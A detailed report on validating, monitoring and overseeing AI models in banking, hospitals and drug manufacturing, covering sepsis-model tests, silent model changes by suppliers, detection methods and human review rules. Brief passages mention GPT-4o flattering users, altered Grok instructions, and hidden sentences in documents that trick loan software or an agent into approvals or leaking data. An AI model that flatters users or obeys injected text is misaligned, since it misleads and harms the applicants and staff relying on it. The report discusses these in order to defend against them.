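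The validation file should list what the tests didn't cover and where the software did badly. "Do not use for handwritten accounts; two errors in 31 cases" is more useful to a loan officer than a page about the general limits of AI. Annex 22 would also require the firm to investigate and justify every departure from its test plan, including any failure to meet a pass mark.

Whoever approves the software needs to be able to refuse it. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge", which it describes as critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about changes. The manager who chose the product isn't independent, and a junior analyst who can't delay the launch lacks the standing.

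Sometimes a bank has to use a model before validation is complete. The Federal Reserve gives an urgent business need as an example, and suggests telling those affected about the model's limits, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. If the bank's old software stops working in two weeks, it might allow the new product to handle loans of up to €5,000 for applicants who are employees while it finishes testing the product on self-employed applicants. The temporary approval should have an end date, because otherwise the bank may never finish the tests.

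### What hospitals found when they tested a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American maker of electronic patient record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, although its workings were proprietary.

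In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's model from outside by comparing its scores with patient records. The records covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

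The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* also reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases in the Michigan test, and that only 12% of its alarms were right. At those rates, in 1,000 stays with 70 cases of sepsis, it would have raised about 190 alarms, found 23 of the cases and missed 47.

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical use. A hospital that read Epic's figure without asking what counted as sepsis would have learned how well the tool predicted sepsis as defined by billing codes, rather than by a definition useful to its clinicians. For the bank, the equivalent is an accuracy figure that counts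 a recommendation as correct whenever it matches an officer's past decision.

The Michigan result was not an isolated case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that several of Epic's prediction models also performed worse in real hospitals than the company's own figures indicated, and that their performance varied a lot.

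In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can train further on their own patients' data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. Epic had reported a range of 0.83 to 0.86, so the supplier's figures were about right this time.

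The hospitals still couldn't have copied one another's settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed an alarm threshold of 14 and another needed 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed more patients. Even at the locally chosen thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the alarms were false. At one site, 30% of patients with sepsis were excluded from the test because they met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available. The model makes no reliable prediction for such patients.

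The four systems tested the new model after they had switched it on, since they depended on sepsis alarms for patient care. This may have made the model look more accurate than it was, because an alarm can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, and the study's definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which is some reassurance.

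A silent test, in which the model runs but nobody sees its scores, avoids the problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent test of the revised model that ran for more than five months in 2024 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The researchers had trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits and stays, and they tested it on 198,494 new ones. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they used.

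The model also performed worse on patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department. On the definition the hospitals had used for training, its AUC was 0.75 for these patients and 0.89 for all patients. About two thirds of the visits in the study were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. Including so many low-risk patients makes a model look better at distinguishing people with sepsis from those without it. A bank could make its loan software look better in the same way by testing it mostly on salaried applicants with no debts.

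Dutta and colleagues mention that Epic gives its customers full details of how it developed the revised model. A hospital couldn't have used those details to decide whether to set the alarm at 14 or 37. The bank could cheaply copy the silent test by running the loan software on a month of live applications while its officers decide as usual, without seeing the software's recommendations.

### Software of unknown provenance

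Long before language models, medical device makers had to deal with parts they could not inspect. IEC 62304, an international standard for medical device software first published in 2006, calls such parts *software of unknown provenance*, or SOUP. The category covers ready-made software that was not developed for medical devices, and older software without adequate development records. A general-purpose language model inside a device fits the first description.

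The standard doesn't require the device maker to obtain the code. The maker has to record the part's name, manufacturer and exact version, and plan for updates and for the part becoming obsolete. If a failure could injure someone, the maker also has to specify what the part must do, how well, and which hardware and software it needs. And it has to check the manufacturer's published list of faults in that version for any that could lead to harm.

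Suppose a device maker uses a language model to extract drug allergies from a patient's notes. The maker could require the model to find at least 99.5% of recorded allergies, name the pinned version and test it against that figure. Checking the model's known faults would be harder. A supplier of conventional software can report that version 4.2 crashes when a date is missing, but a language model's failures are mostly tendencies, and developers rarely publish a list of them for each version. If the supplier replaces the model without changing its name, the maker can't tell which version it is using.

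The standard's approach to risk may be more useful than its paperwork. To work out the software's class, which determines how strictly it must be developed, a maker has to assume that the software will fail and consider what would happen next. The maker can argue for a lower class because a pharmacist's separate allergy check would catch the error before the patient took the drug, but not because the model is right 99.5% of the time.

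### The draft that would bar language models

Annex 22 sets stricter rules for medicines factories. It applies to critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The model must be static, so it doesn't keep learning during use, and deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. The draft states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". They can be used for other work if qualified people take responsibility for checking the output.

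Regulators consulted on the draft from July to October 2025. They received about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected to publish the final document by the end of 2026, according to its notes from a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). At that meeting, industry groups asked for a way to use generative AI even in critical work, as long as a strong framework was in place to manage the risk.

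The regulators have moved some way towards them. In April, a conference report by Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations* listed opposition to banning particular technologies among the most significant themes in the comments. In May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's working group of inspectors, told Cell & Gene (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, 2026) that the drafters would decide whether to consider a model's impact on the product and the patient, and how to reduce the risks, instead of whether the model is deterministic.

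EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. The list of questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* shows that the matter was unsettled. EMA asked how reliably *guardrails*, the filters and checks around a model, can stop invented data, and whether for some decisions no combination of guardrails and human checks would be enough. It also raised the problem of guardrails that run on another company's computers, where a manufacturer may not see changes or be able to send an auditor.

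Pharmaceutical Online reported that the rules were still a draft on 4 November 2026. The inspectors planned to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of the year. Until a new text appears, the published proposal is still a ban, and a drug maker that uses a language model in critical work is relying on the wording to change.

### Ban the model, or judge the use?

The best argument for a ban comes from the sample-size arithmetic. Suppose that releasing a contaminated batch could kill someone, and a manufacturer will accept no more than one wrong release in 100,000 decisions. By the same calculation as for the hospital notes that Pieces' software drafts, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 cases without an error. A factory that makes 500 such decisions a year would take 600 years to collect them. With conventional software, engineers can read the code and reason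 about what it will do in cases they haven't tested, but with a model they can't inspect, they have only the tests and can't practically run enough of them.

The draft's other safeguards are also weak for language models. Annex 22 calls for the system to record which features of the data led to each result, and to mark a case "undecided" when its confidence is low. Drapeau objects that a language model's account of its reasons is more output, which may not describe how it reached the answer. Its statistical confidence in the next word doesn't show that the sentence is true. A supplier can also change a hosted model without triggering the manufacturer's change controls.

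A ban is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can tell far more quickly whether a factory uses a language model than she can judge a 200-page risk assessment of that model.

The opponents reply that drug factories already deal with variation. Biological tests vary between runs, as do the people who perform them, and manufacturers control both with limits, training and repeated checks. ISPE adds that risk comes in degrees, while the draft divides uses only into critical and non-critical and does not define "direct impact". Financial authorities already lean towards judging how a technology is used. The Financial Stability Board, for example, favours approaches that are proportionate to the risk and neutral about the technology.

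The draft's boundary between allowed and excluded models is also odd. It would exclude a language model even if a manufacturer downloaded it, ran it on its own machines and turned off random sampling, making it static and deterministic. An image classifier with millions of learned numbers could still qualify, though no engineer could interpret those numbers either.

It seems better to judge each use by requiring the firm to show either that it can test for the error rate it needs or that something outside the model will catch errors in time. Some critical uses will fail this requirement. Suppose a language model drafts the text for a medicine's label, and an ordinary program compares every character with the approved wording before printing. The model could be wrong in 5% of cases without any bad labels leaving the factory. If a model alone decided whether to release an injectable medicine,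 the firm could show neither, and a ban would be right.

A model that the supplier updates at will should not be used for critical work under either approach. The loan software could meet the condition if the software company keeps the model at a fixed version. A test with 2,000 applications is large enough to measure an error rate of 1%, but the bank would still have to decide what it owes the 100 people a month whose incomes the software may misread.

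## Changes, outages and withdrawal by the supplier

A test with 2,000 applications shows how the loan software performed in the week of the test, but the bank wants to rely on the result for a year or more. During that time, the host and the model developer will keep changing the machines, filters and settings that affect each answer, and either may withdraw the model.

### What can change behind the same name

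The host of a model uses the model's name to route a request, but the name doesn't identify everything that then happens to the request, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). They argue that even a dated version keeps only the name constant, and that customers can't check whether everything behind it has stayed the same.

| What can change | What the bank might notice | Does a pinned version fix it? |
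|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model reads the same accounts differently | Yes, if the supplier keeps its promise |
| Hidden instructions added by the supplier | The model becomes more cautious about money matters | Only if the promise covers them |
| Safety filters | A filter blocks a gunsmith's accounts | Often not |
| Numerical precision (how many digits the computer keeps) | A few borderline recommendations change | It should, but the promise may not mention it |
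| Hardware and the software that runs the model | Small differences, or occasional nonsense | No |
| Routing (which machine gets the request) | Some applicants get worse answers than others | No |
| Retrieved documents | Recommendations follow a new lending policy | No |

Suppliers can also provide different versions of a service under the same name to different customers or countries, for example while they test an update on a tenth of their users.

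In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the model's name stayed the same, so users couldn't tell which version they were using. Changes to a chatbot's hidden instructions can also cause problems. In three incidents in 2025, the Grok chatbot on X ran on altered instructions. Its maker, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recount in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).

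### Three faults that pinning would not have prevented

In August and September 2025, some answers from Anthropic's Claude models got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, attributes the decline to three faults in the company's infrastructure.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model, initially 0.8%, went to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A user who had reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again with follow-up questions.

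The second fault was a wrong setting on one type of server, which occasionally made the model choose very unlikely words. The answer to a question in English might have Thai characters in the middle. The third came from new code for choosing each word, which exposed a hidden fault in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips. That hidden fault sometimes excluded the most probable next word from the choices.

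Customers' exposure depended on which company hosted the model. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's cloud. The other two faults didn't affect either platform. If the loan software makes one request per application, the worst rate on Anthropic's own service would have affected more than 50 applicants a day, compared with fewer than one at the worst rate on Bedrock.

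Anthropic's usual tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. According to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic told customers on 12 September that it had found the causes. By then, 38 days had passed since the first fault began, and the loan software could have processed about 12,500 applications. The company has since promised to test quality continuously on its live systems.

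### Why the same settings give different answers

The bank could check for such faults itself by sending the same application every night, with the random choice of words switched off, and comparing the answers. An alarm triggered by a single changed word would probably go off far too often.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment with a large open-weights model. The researchers asked the model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model generates. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

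The differences come from rounding, which depends on the order in which a server adds numbers. The number of requests the server handles together affects that order, so the carpenter's answer can depend on how busy the host is.

With modified software, the researchers got 1,000 identical answers. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, such software took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. A bank that runs downloaded weights could accept the delay and treat any difference in the answers as a reason to investigate. With a hosted model, the bank normally has to judge differences statistically.

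### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a way to check whether a commercial service is running the model it advertises. The test has five steps:

1. Choose some prompts. One of their sets had 25 short passages from Wikipedia, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and as many from the service.
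3. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same character. Do this for every pair.
4. Average the results within the trusted set (*A*), within the service's set (*B*) and between the two sets (*C*), then calculate the distance *D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and *D* is close to zero.
5. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets and calculate *D* again. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real *D* is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation.

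In simulations, this kind of test detected changes such as compression of the weights in a median of 77.4% of attempts. The researchers then checked 31 offerings of Meta's Llama models from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each check cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services passed. The researchers disclose this and say that no tested company saw the results before publication.

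Those results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about the same companies today. The method is still useful to the bank. It does not need a trusted copy if it saves a few hundred answers during its first validation and compares later answers with them. A positive result means only that the answers are different, and the later ones could be better.

The test is weakest when only some requests go to another model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original. When a fifth of the answers came from the compressed model, the test detected the substitution hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm. It might also have missed Anthropic's routing fault, which affected 16% of requests in its worst hour. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell compressed models from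 the originals by their text alone, but these did no better than chance.

### Cheaper alarms

Some hosts return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. These reveal more than the text does, because a change in the model that is too small to alter the words still shifts the probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company offers a model) every hour for more than four months, and tracked these probabilities. Monitoring one endpoint this way would cost about 14 cents a year at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

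They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weights models, whose users might have expected more stability. Some of the 37 may not have been real. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The method also can't be used on most services, because it needs probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace returned.

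*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model using only the text it returns. The method uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model can alter which word is more likely. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. According to Together AI's public changelog, one occurred because the company had begun to answer requests for one Mistral model with a different, larger one. Hourly checks would have cost only about 50 cents a year per endpoint, because the researchers chose cheap models.

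A supplier could make all this easier by labelling each answer with the configuration that produced it. OpenAI has offered such a label, but Ristea and Mavroudis found it of little use. They sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, and the four dated versions each returned between 37 and 163 different labels. OpenAI doesn't publicly document exactly what the label means, so many of these may reflect harmless differences between machines. The hourly probability checks in 2025 had found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The two results suggest that a label can change much more often than the model's behaviour, so a bank that retested after every new label would be testing constantly.

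The software company should run these alarms because it holds the account with the host. The bank should ask for the results, since its loan officers don't automatically receive the alarms.

### Proof from the hardware

*Attestation* could replace some of this guesswork. The host runs the model in a sealed part of the processor, and the hardware produces a signed record of the software and weights loaded there. The customer compares this record with the one for the version it approved, and the two won't match if the host has loaded different weights.

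Cai and colleagues measured how much the sealed system slowed a small Llama model. With 64 requests at once, the model produced about 3% less text per second, and the first word took 79 milliseconds instead of 68. Speed therefore seems a weak reason to refuse the sealed system. The larger obstacle is that the supplier has to offer attestation. Ristea and Mavroudis wrote in May 2026 that AI services still lacked the system of keys needed for attestation at commercial scale. They added that attestation does not protect against a supplier that controls the whole process.

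Attestation would show the bank that the approved version is running, but not that it reads payslips correctly. If the record also covered the server's settings, it could have exposed Anthropic's routing fault. But the record would then change after every update, including harmless ones, and somebody would have to decide which updates matter.

### How many applications a retest needs

When an alarm goes off, the bank wants to know whether the software now makes worse recommendations. If the software agreed with senior staff on 96% of test applications in January, a fall to 93% would mean 300 more doubtful recommendations a month.

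If the bank uses different applications for each run, the number it needs per run is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.96 and *p*₂ is 0.93. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. So:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0651) / 0.0009 ≈ 900

The bank needs about 900 applications in January and another 900 now, and they must be independent, as in the first validation. To detect a fall of only one point, from 96% to 95%, it would need about 6,700 each time.

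Running the same applications through both versions can reduce the work. The bank then compares each application with itself, so it no longer matters that one batch might happen to be harder than the other. Only applications on which the two versions differ carry any information. Let *b* be the share that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and *c* the share that went the other way:

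*n* = 7.84 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²

If *b* is 4% and *c* is 1%, agreement still falls by three points, but about 430 applications are enough. Senior staff also only have to work out the correct answers once.

The saving depends on the two versions making mostly the same mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, *b* is about 6.7% and *c* about 3.7%, and the formula gives 900 again. The bank can't know beforehand how much the mistakes will overlap, but it can run the old version twice to see how much its answers vary by chance.

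Repeating the full retest every night with a 5% threshold would give the bank about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. It makes more sense to run the lightweight alarm continuously and do the full retest when it goes off, after a change notice and perhaps once a quarter.

### Notice, parallel running and rollback

Changes are much easier to manage when the supplier announces them. A useful notice states what will change and when, any weaknesses the supplier already knows about, and how long the old version will remain available. The bank can then sort changes by how much checking they need.

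| Change | What happens before it goes live |
|---|---|
| New wording on the loan officer's screen | The software company tells the bank |
| Edit to the standing instructions | Retest with the saved applications |
| New model version | Retest, two weeks of parallel running, approval by someone who can refuse |
| Urgent security fix | Notice the same day, a short test, and the full retest afterwards |

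During parallel running, both versions of the model process every application, but loan officers see only the old version's recommendation. The bank receives about 4,700 applications in two weeks. If the versions disagree on 5% of them, staff have about 230 cases to study. These cases come from current applicants, whereas the saved test set gradually goes out of date. The bank pays for both versions during this time, and the supplier has to keep both available.

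Rollback works only if the old version still exists and the software company has kept the instructions that went with it. When the fault is in the host's machines, the bank has nothing to roll back. In September 2025, Anthropic could reverse its faulty changes, but its customers could only wait, switch to another host or do the work themselves.

In December 2022, the US Congress allowed makers of medical devices to have some future changes approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews it as part of an application for the device. After approval, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

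For example, the maker of the software that measures tumours could plan to retrain its model on images from a new type of scanner and release the retrained model only if its average error stays below two millimetres on 500 new scans. This works well for changes the maker controls. If another company hosts the model, the maker can't reasonably ask the FDA to approve whatever that company releases next, because the FDA expects specific changes that the maker can test. The maker could name the successor to its pinned version, but it may know almost nothing about it when it applies.

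A bank could apply the FDA's idea too. Its approval committee could decide in January which changes need only a successful retest to go ahead, so that a small edit in May doesn't have to wait for the June meeting.

### Does pinning delay security fixes?

Security staff have good reason to dislike pinned versions. Suppose attackers discover that a certain sentence hidden in a set of accounts makes the model recommend approval. The developer trains a new version that ignores the sentence, but the bank's validation covers only the old version, so the bank stays on that version for four months while the trick spreads.

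Many fixes don't change the model's weights, though. The host can repair its operating system and network while the model stays the same, and the software company can filter out the hidden sentence before the model sees it. A pin mainly delays fixes that have to be trained into the model, for as long as the bank's checks take. A retest on 430 saved applications whose answers staff have already checked might take a day.

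Fixes can also do damage. Anthropic's third fault appeared after its engineers rewrote code to correct an older rounding problem. They removed a workaround from December 2024 that they thought they no longer needed, but it had been hiding a deeper fault. A new safety filter could similarly disrupt the loan software if it wrongly flagged a pharmacist's stock list as a drug deal.

The objection is a good reason to have a fast route for urgent fixes, but a weak reason to let the supplier change everything at will. It is stronger for an agent. An attacker can trick the ordinary loan software into making a wrong recommendation, which an officer may catch, but might trick the agent into emailing out other applicants' bank statements. If a serious weakness affects the agent, the bank should switch off its email access that day and test the new version afterwards.

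### Retirement dates and outages

If the supplier gives 60 days' notice before it retires a pinned version, and the software company needs 20 days to adapt its instructions to the new version, the bank has 40 left. A week for the retest, two weeks of parallel running and a week for approval leave 12 days to fix whatever goes wrong. A drug maker whose change committee meets once a month could easily miss the date. It's better to plan the move as soon as the supplier publishes a retirement date, or to set a date before the supplier does.

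The bank should also ask what happens to requests for the old version after that date. For a regulated use, it is safer for them to fail with an error message, because somebody notices at once. If the host quietly passes them to another model, as Together AI did with the Mistral model, the software keeps working but the bank's validation no longer applies.

Outages are shorter but come without notice. A service whose supplier promises 99.9% availability can still be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the loan software needs three such services and they fail independently, it could be down for more than two hours. A loan applicant can wait that long, but nurses who rely on a sepsis alarm need to know immediately when it stops, because a screen without alerts could also mean that every patient is stable.

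The software also has to fail safely. When the model returns no result, the officer should see "No recommendation", and the application should join the staff queue. If the software treated a missing result as "no problems found", it would approve loans during an outage.

### A second supplier, or the bank's own staff

The simplest backup is the same model on a second host. This protects against a failure of the first host's computers, but not against the developer withdrawing the model. The bank also has to test the model on both hosts, since it can behave differently on each. The results for the Llama models suggest this, as does Anthropic's routing fault, whose effects differed greatly between hosts.

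A model from another developer protects the bank against more risks, but it needs its own instructions, validation and retests, and the bank may never use it. The bank can reduce this work by validating the second model only for the simplest applications, such as loans of up to €5,000 to employees. The bank should check that the backup is separate, because two competing loan products may call the same model. It could also run a model from downloaded weights, which no supplier can switch off, though that model may perform less well.

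Manual work suits short interruptions. The officers normally deal with about 40 referred applications a day. If overtime doubles that to 80, the backlog still grows by about 250 a day. After a five-day outage, roughly 1,270 people are waiting, and the software can process their applications within hours of its return. If the supplier withdraws permanently and a replacement takes three months, the backlog exceeds 22,000. Long before then, the bank would have to stop accepting some applications or hire many more people.

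An exit plan should have separate procedures for an outage of a few hours and for the permanent loss of a supplier. To prepare for a permanent loss, the bank needs its own copies of the test applications, correct answers, logs and lending policy, along with a contractual right to the software company's instructions. Without the test applications and answers, the bank would have to spend weeks rebuilding them before it could judge any replacement.

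### When access ends for legal reasons

A customer may have to stop using a service even when the supplier is solvent and the service works well. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026. Three days later, it ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

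On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). In August, a federal judge in San Francisco had found a parallel designation under a different law unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

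The restrictions cover the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' work for the Pentagon, so they don't stop an ordinary bank from using it to assess loans. A drug maker that sells vaccines to the US military might have to keep Claude out of that work. The 180 days, counted from the order, ended on 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled. A customer facing such a deadline can't wait for the courts before it starts looking for a replacement.

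The government argued that the military couldn't depend on Anthropic because the company might, in the words of Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), "pull the plug at any time" over its views. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk. This reasoning also reaches beyond this dispute, because under it a supplier can count as a risk for what it could still do to the model, even if it has done nothing wrong so far.

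*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry group CCIA, objects that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. This concern seems fair, because nearly every supplier of a hosted model can change it, switch it off and restrict its use. Suppliers use the same control to deliver security fixes. The court decided only whether the department had sufficient grounds under a procurement law, so the ruling is not evidence that Claude works badly.

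A bank can take the supplier's influence seriously and still use some hosted models. It can ask who may suspend the account and how much notice they must give. It can also ask the software company to rehearse moving the product to another developer's model and run the 430 saved applications through it. The company would then know whether the move takes three weeks or eight months, and eight months would be too long for a deadline like the Pentagon's.

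## Human review when a supplier controls part of the system

If the software company needs eight months to move to another model, the bank has to keep using the current one until then. Its main safeguard is its loan officers, who can check recommendations before they affect anyone. How much the officers can do depends on what the suppliers let them see and stop.

### Six forms of oversight

Human oversight is the tenth of the Financial Stability Board's twelve practices. The board's June draft lists six common forms of oversight, which a firm can combine.

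| Form | In the loan software | Where it fits among the five arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop: a person approves every decision | An officer signs off each recommendation | Most useful before an agent acts, or just after the supplier has changed a model that it updates at will |
| AI-in-the-loop: software watches and people respond to its alerts | A program warns staff that refusals of sole traders are rising | Easiest with downloaded weights, because the bank holds all the logs |
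| Human-on-the-loop: people step in periodically or when necessary | Officers see only the applications with uncertain results | A pinned version, because the bank has tested which results deserve a closer look |
| Human-in-command: people decide how much the system may do | A committee limits automatic approvals to €5,000 | Mainly agents |
| Kill switch: people halt or restrict the system | The bank stops using the recommendations | All five, but the bank can shut down the model itself only if it runs the weights |
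| Contestability: people can appeal | The carpenter asks for a fresh decision | All five; if the bank has added its own data, someone should also check the policy passage the software used |

Labels for human review don't mean the same thing everywhere. The Board's "human-on-the-loop" includes a person who intervenes only occasionally. In the OCC's framework for US bank examiners, as Morrison Foerster summarises it, the term generally means active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. If the software company promises "human-on-the-loop review", the bank should ask how often a person will check the system.

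The framework also suggests that the level of human involvement could depend on how many cases there are and whether the bank can reverse a mistake. For example, a bank can phone a wrongly refused applicant the next day, but it can't unsend an email. The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text. This is the easiest kind of human review because there was only one document to check, with no others waiting.

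Drug manufacturers use similar categories. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisory mode, common in batch release, in which the AI recommends and a person decides. In a collaborative mode, people and AI analyse data together, for example to find the cause of a fault. People can also override the AI when they have information that the AI lacks.

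The Board's final October version goes further on agents than the draft. It calls for more intensive oversight of riskier uses and for clear triggers that make an agent ask a person for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). For example, the loan agent could have to ask for approval before refusing a loan because of something it found on the web.

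The Board also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that they don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This seems right. A manager who has watched a new colleague handle ten difficult applications can reasonably assume that the colleague will manage an easy one, but an agent that has handled the same ten might still fail on an easy one.

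### What the AI Act asks of each side

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, here the software company, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider builds some oversight measures into the product, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer, here the bank, to carry out.

The software company could build a screen that shows each payslip next to the income the model extracted from it. It could also instruct the bank to have a second officer review every refusal. Together, these measures must let the officers understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The officers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

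Article 26 requires the bank to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must also monitor the system, although complying with the governance rules in financial services law counts as doing so. If it has reason to think that using the software as instructed endangers people's rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Both articles apply to loan software from 2 December 2027.

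Neither article specifies how much time an officer should have for each application. The bank could appoint competent people with full authority to overrule the software and then give them 90 seconds per case. "Support" ought to include enough time, but a regulator would have to argue that it does.

The division also depends on the software company knowing what the officers should look out for. If only the model developer knows about the trouble with merged cells, the software company can't design a warning for it. If the bank becomes the provider, for example by turning a general office assistant into a lending tool, it has to design the oversight as well as carry it out.

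### What the loan officer needs to see

| What she needs | Who has it | What she could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's payslips and accounts | Bank | The software took a quarter's income for a year's |
| The policy passage the software used | Software company | The recommendation follows last year's policy |
| A sign of how uncertain the result is | Software company | Two runs out of five gave the opposite answer |
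| The model version | Host and developer, and the software company if they tell it | The model changed on Monday, so her experience may no longer apply |
| Known failures | Developer and software company | This payslip has merged cells |
| Results for similar applicants | Bank | Refusals of carpenters have doubled |

The bank itself holds only two of these six items. It also has to show them on the officer's screen, because officers often won't bother to open another program and search for the accounts.

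Uncertainty is the hardest thing to show honestly. Romero-Obon and colleagues propose giving factory staff confidence scores and tools that estimate how much each measurement contributed to a prediction. That works reasonably well for a model that predicts a tablet's quality from temperature and pressure. For a language model, a "92% confident" label is useful only if about 92% of the recommendations with that label are right. The bank can check this on its test applications. If the labels are inaccurate, the screen could instead show how many repeated runs gave the same recommendation.

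Warnings about known failures are most useful when each one appears on the cases it applies to. An officer won't remember a list of 40 weaknesses, but she'll probably check the income if a warning appears whenever a payslip has merged cells.

The Financial Stability Board suggests recording when people override the AI and using the pattern to improve the system and its oversight. If the software learned from each correction immediately, it would soon differ from the version a bank had validated. It's safer to collect the corrections and use them for the next version, which the bank can then test.

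### What the bank's stop control reaches

When the bank presses its stop button, it stops using the model's answers, but the model keeps running for the host's other customers. Any applications the bank has already sent stay on the host's computers for as long as the terms allow. An agent that runs on the software company's servers may also have emails queued to send.

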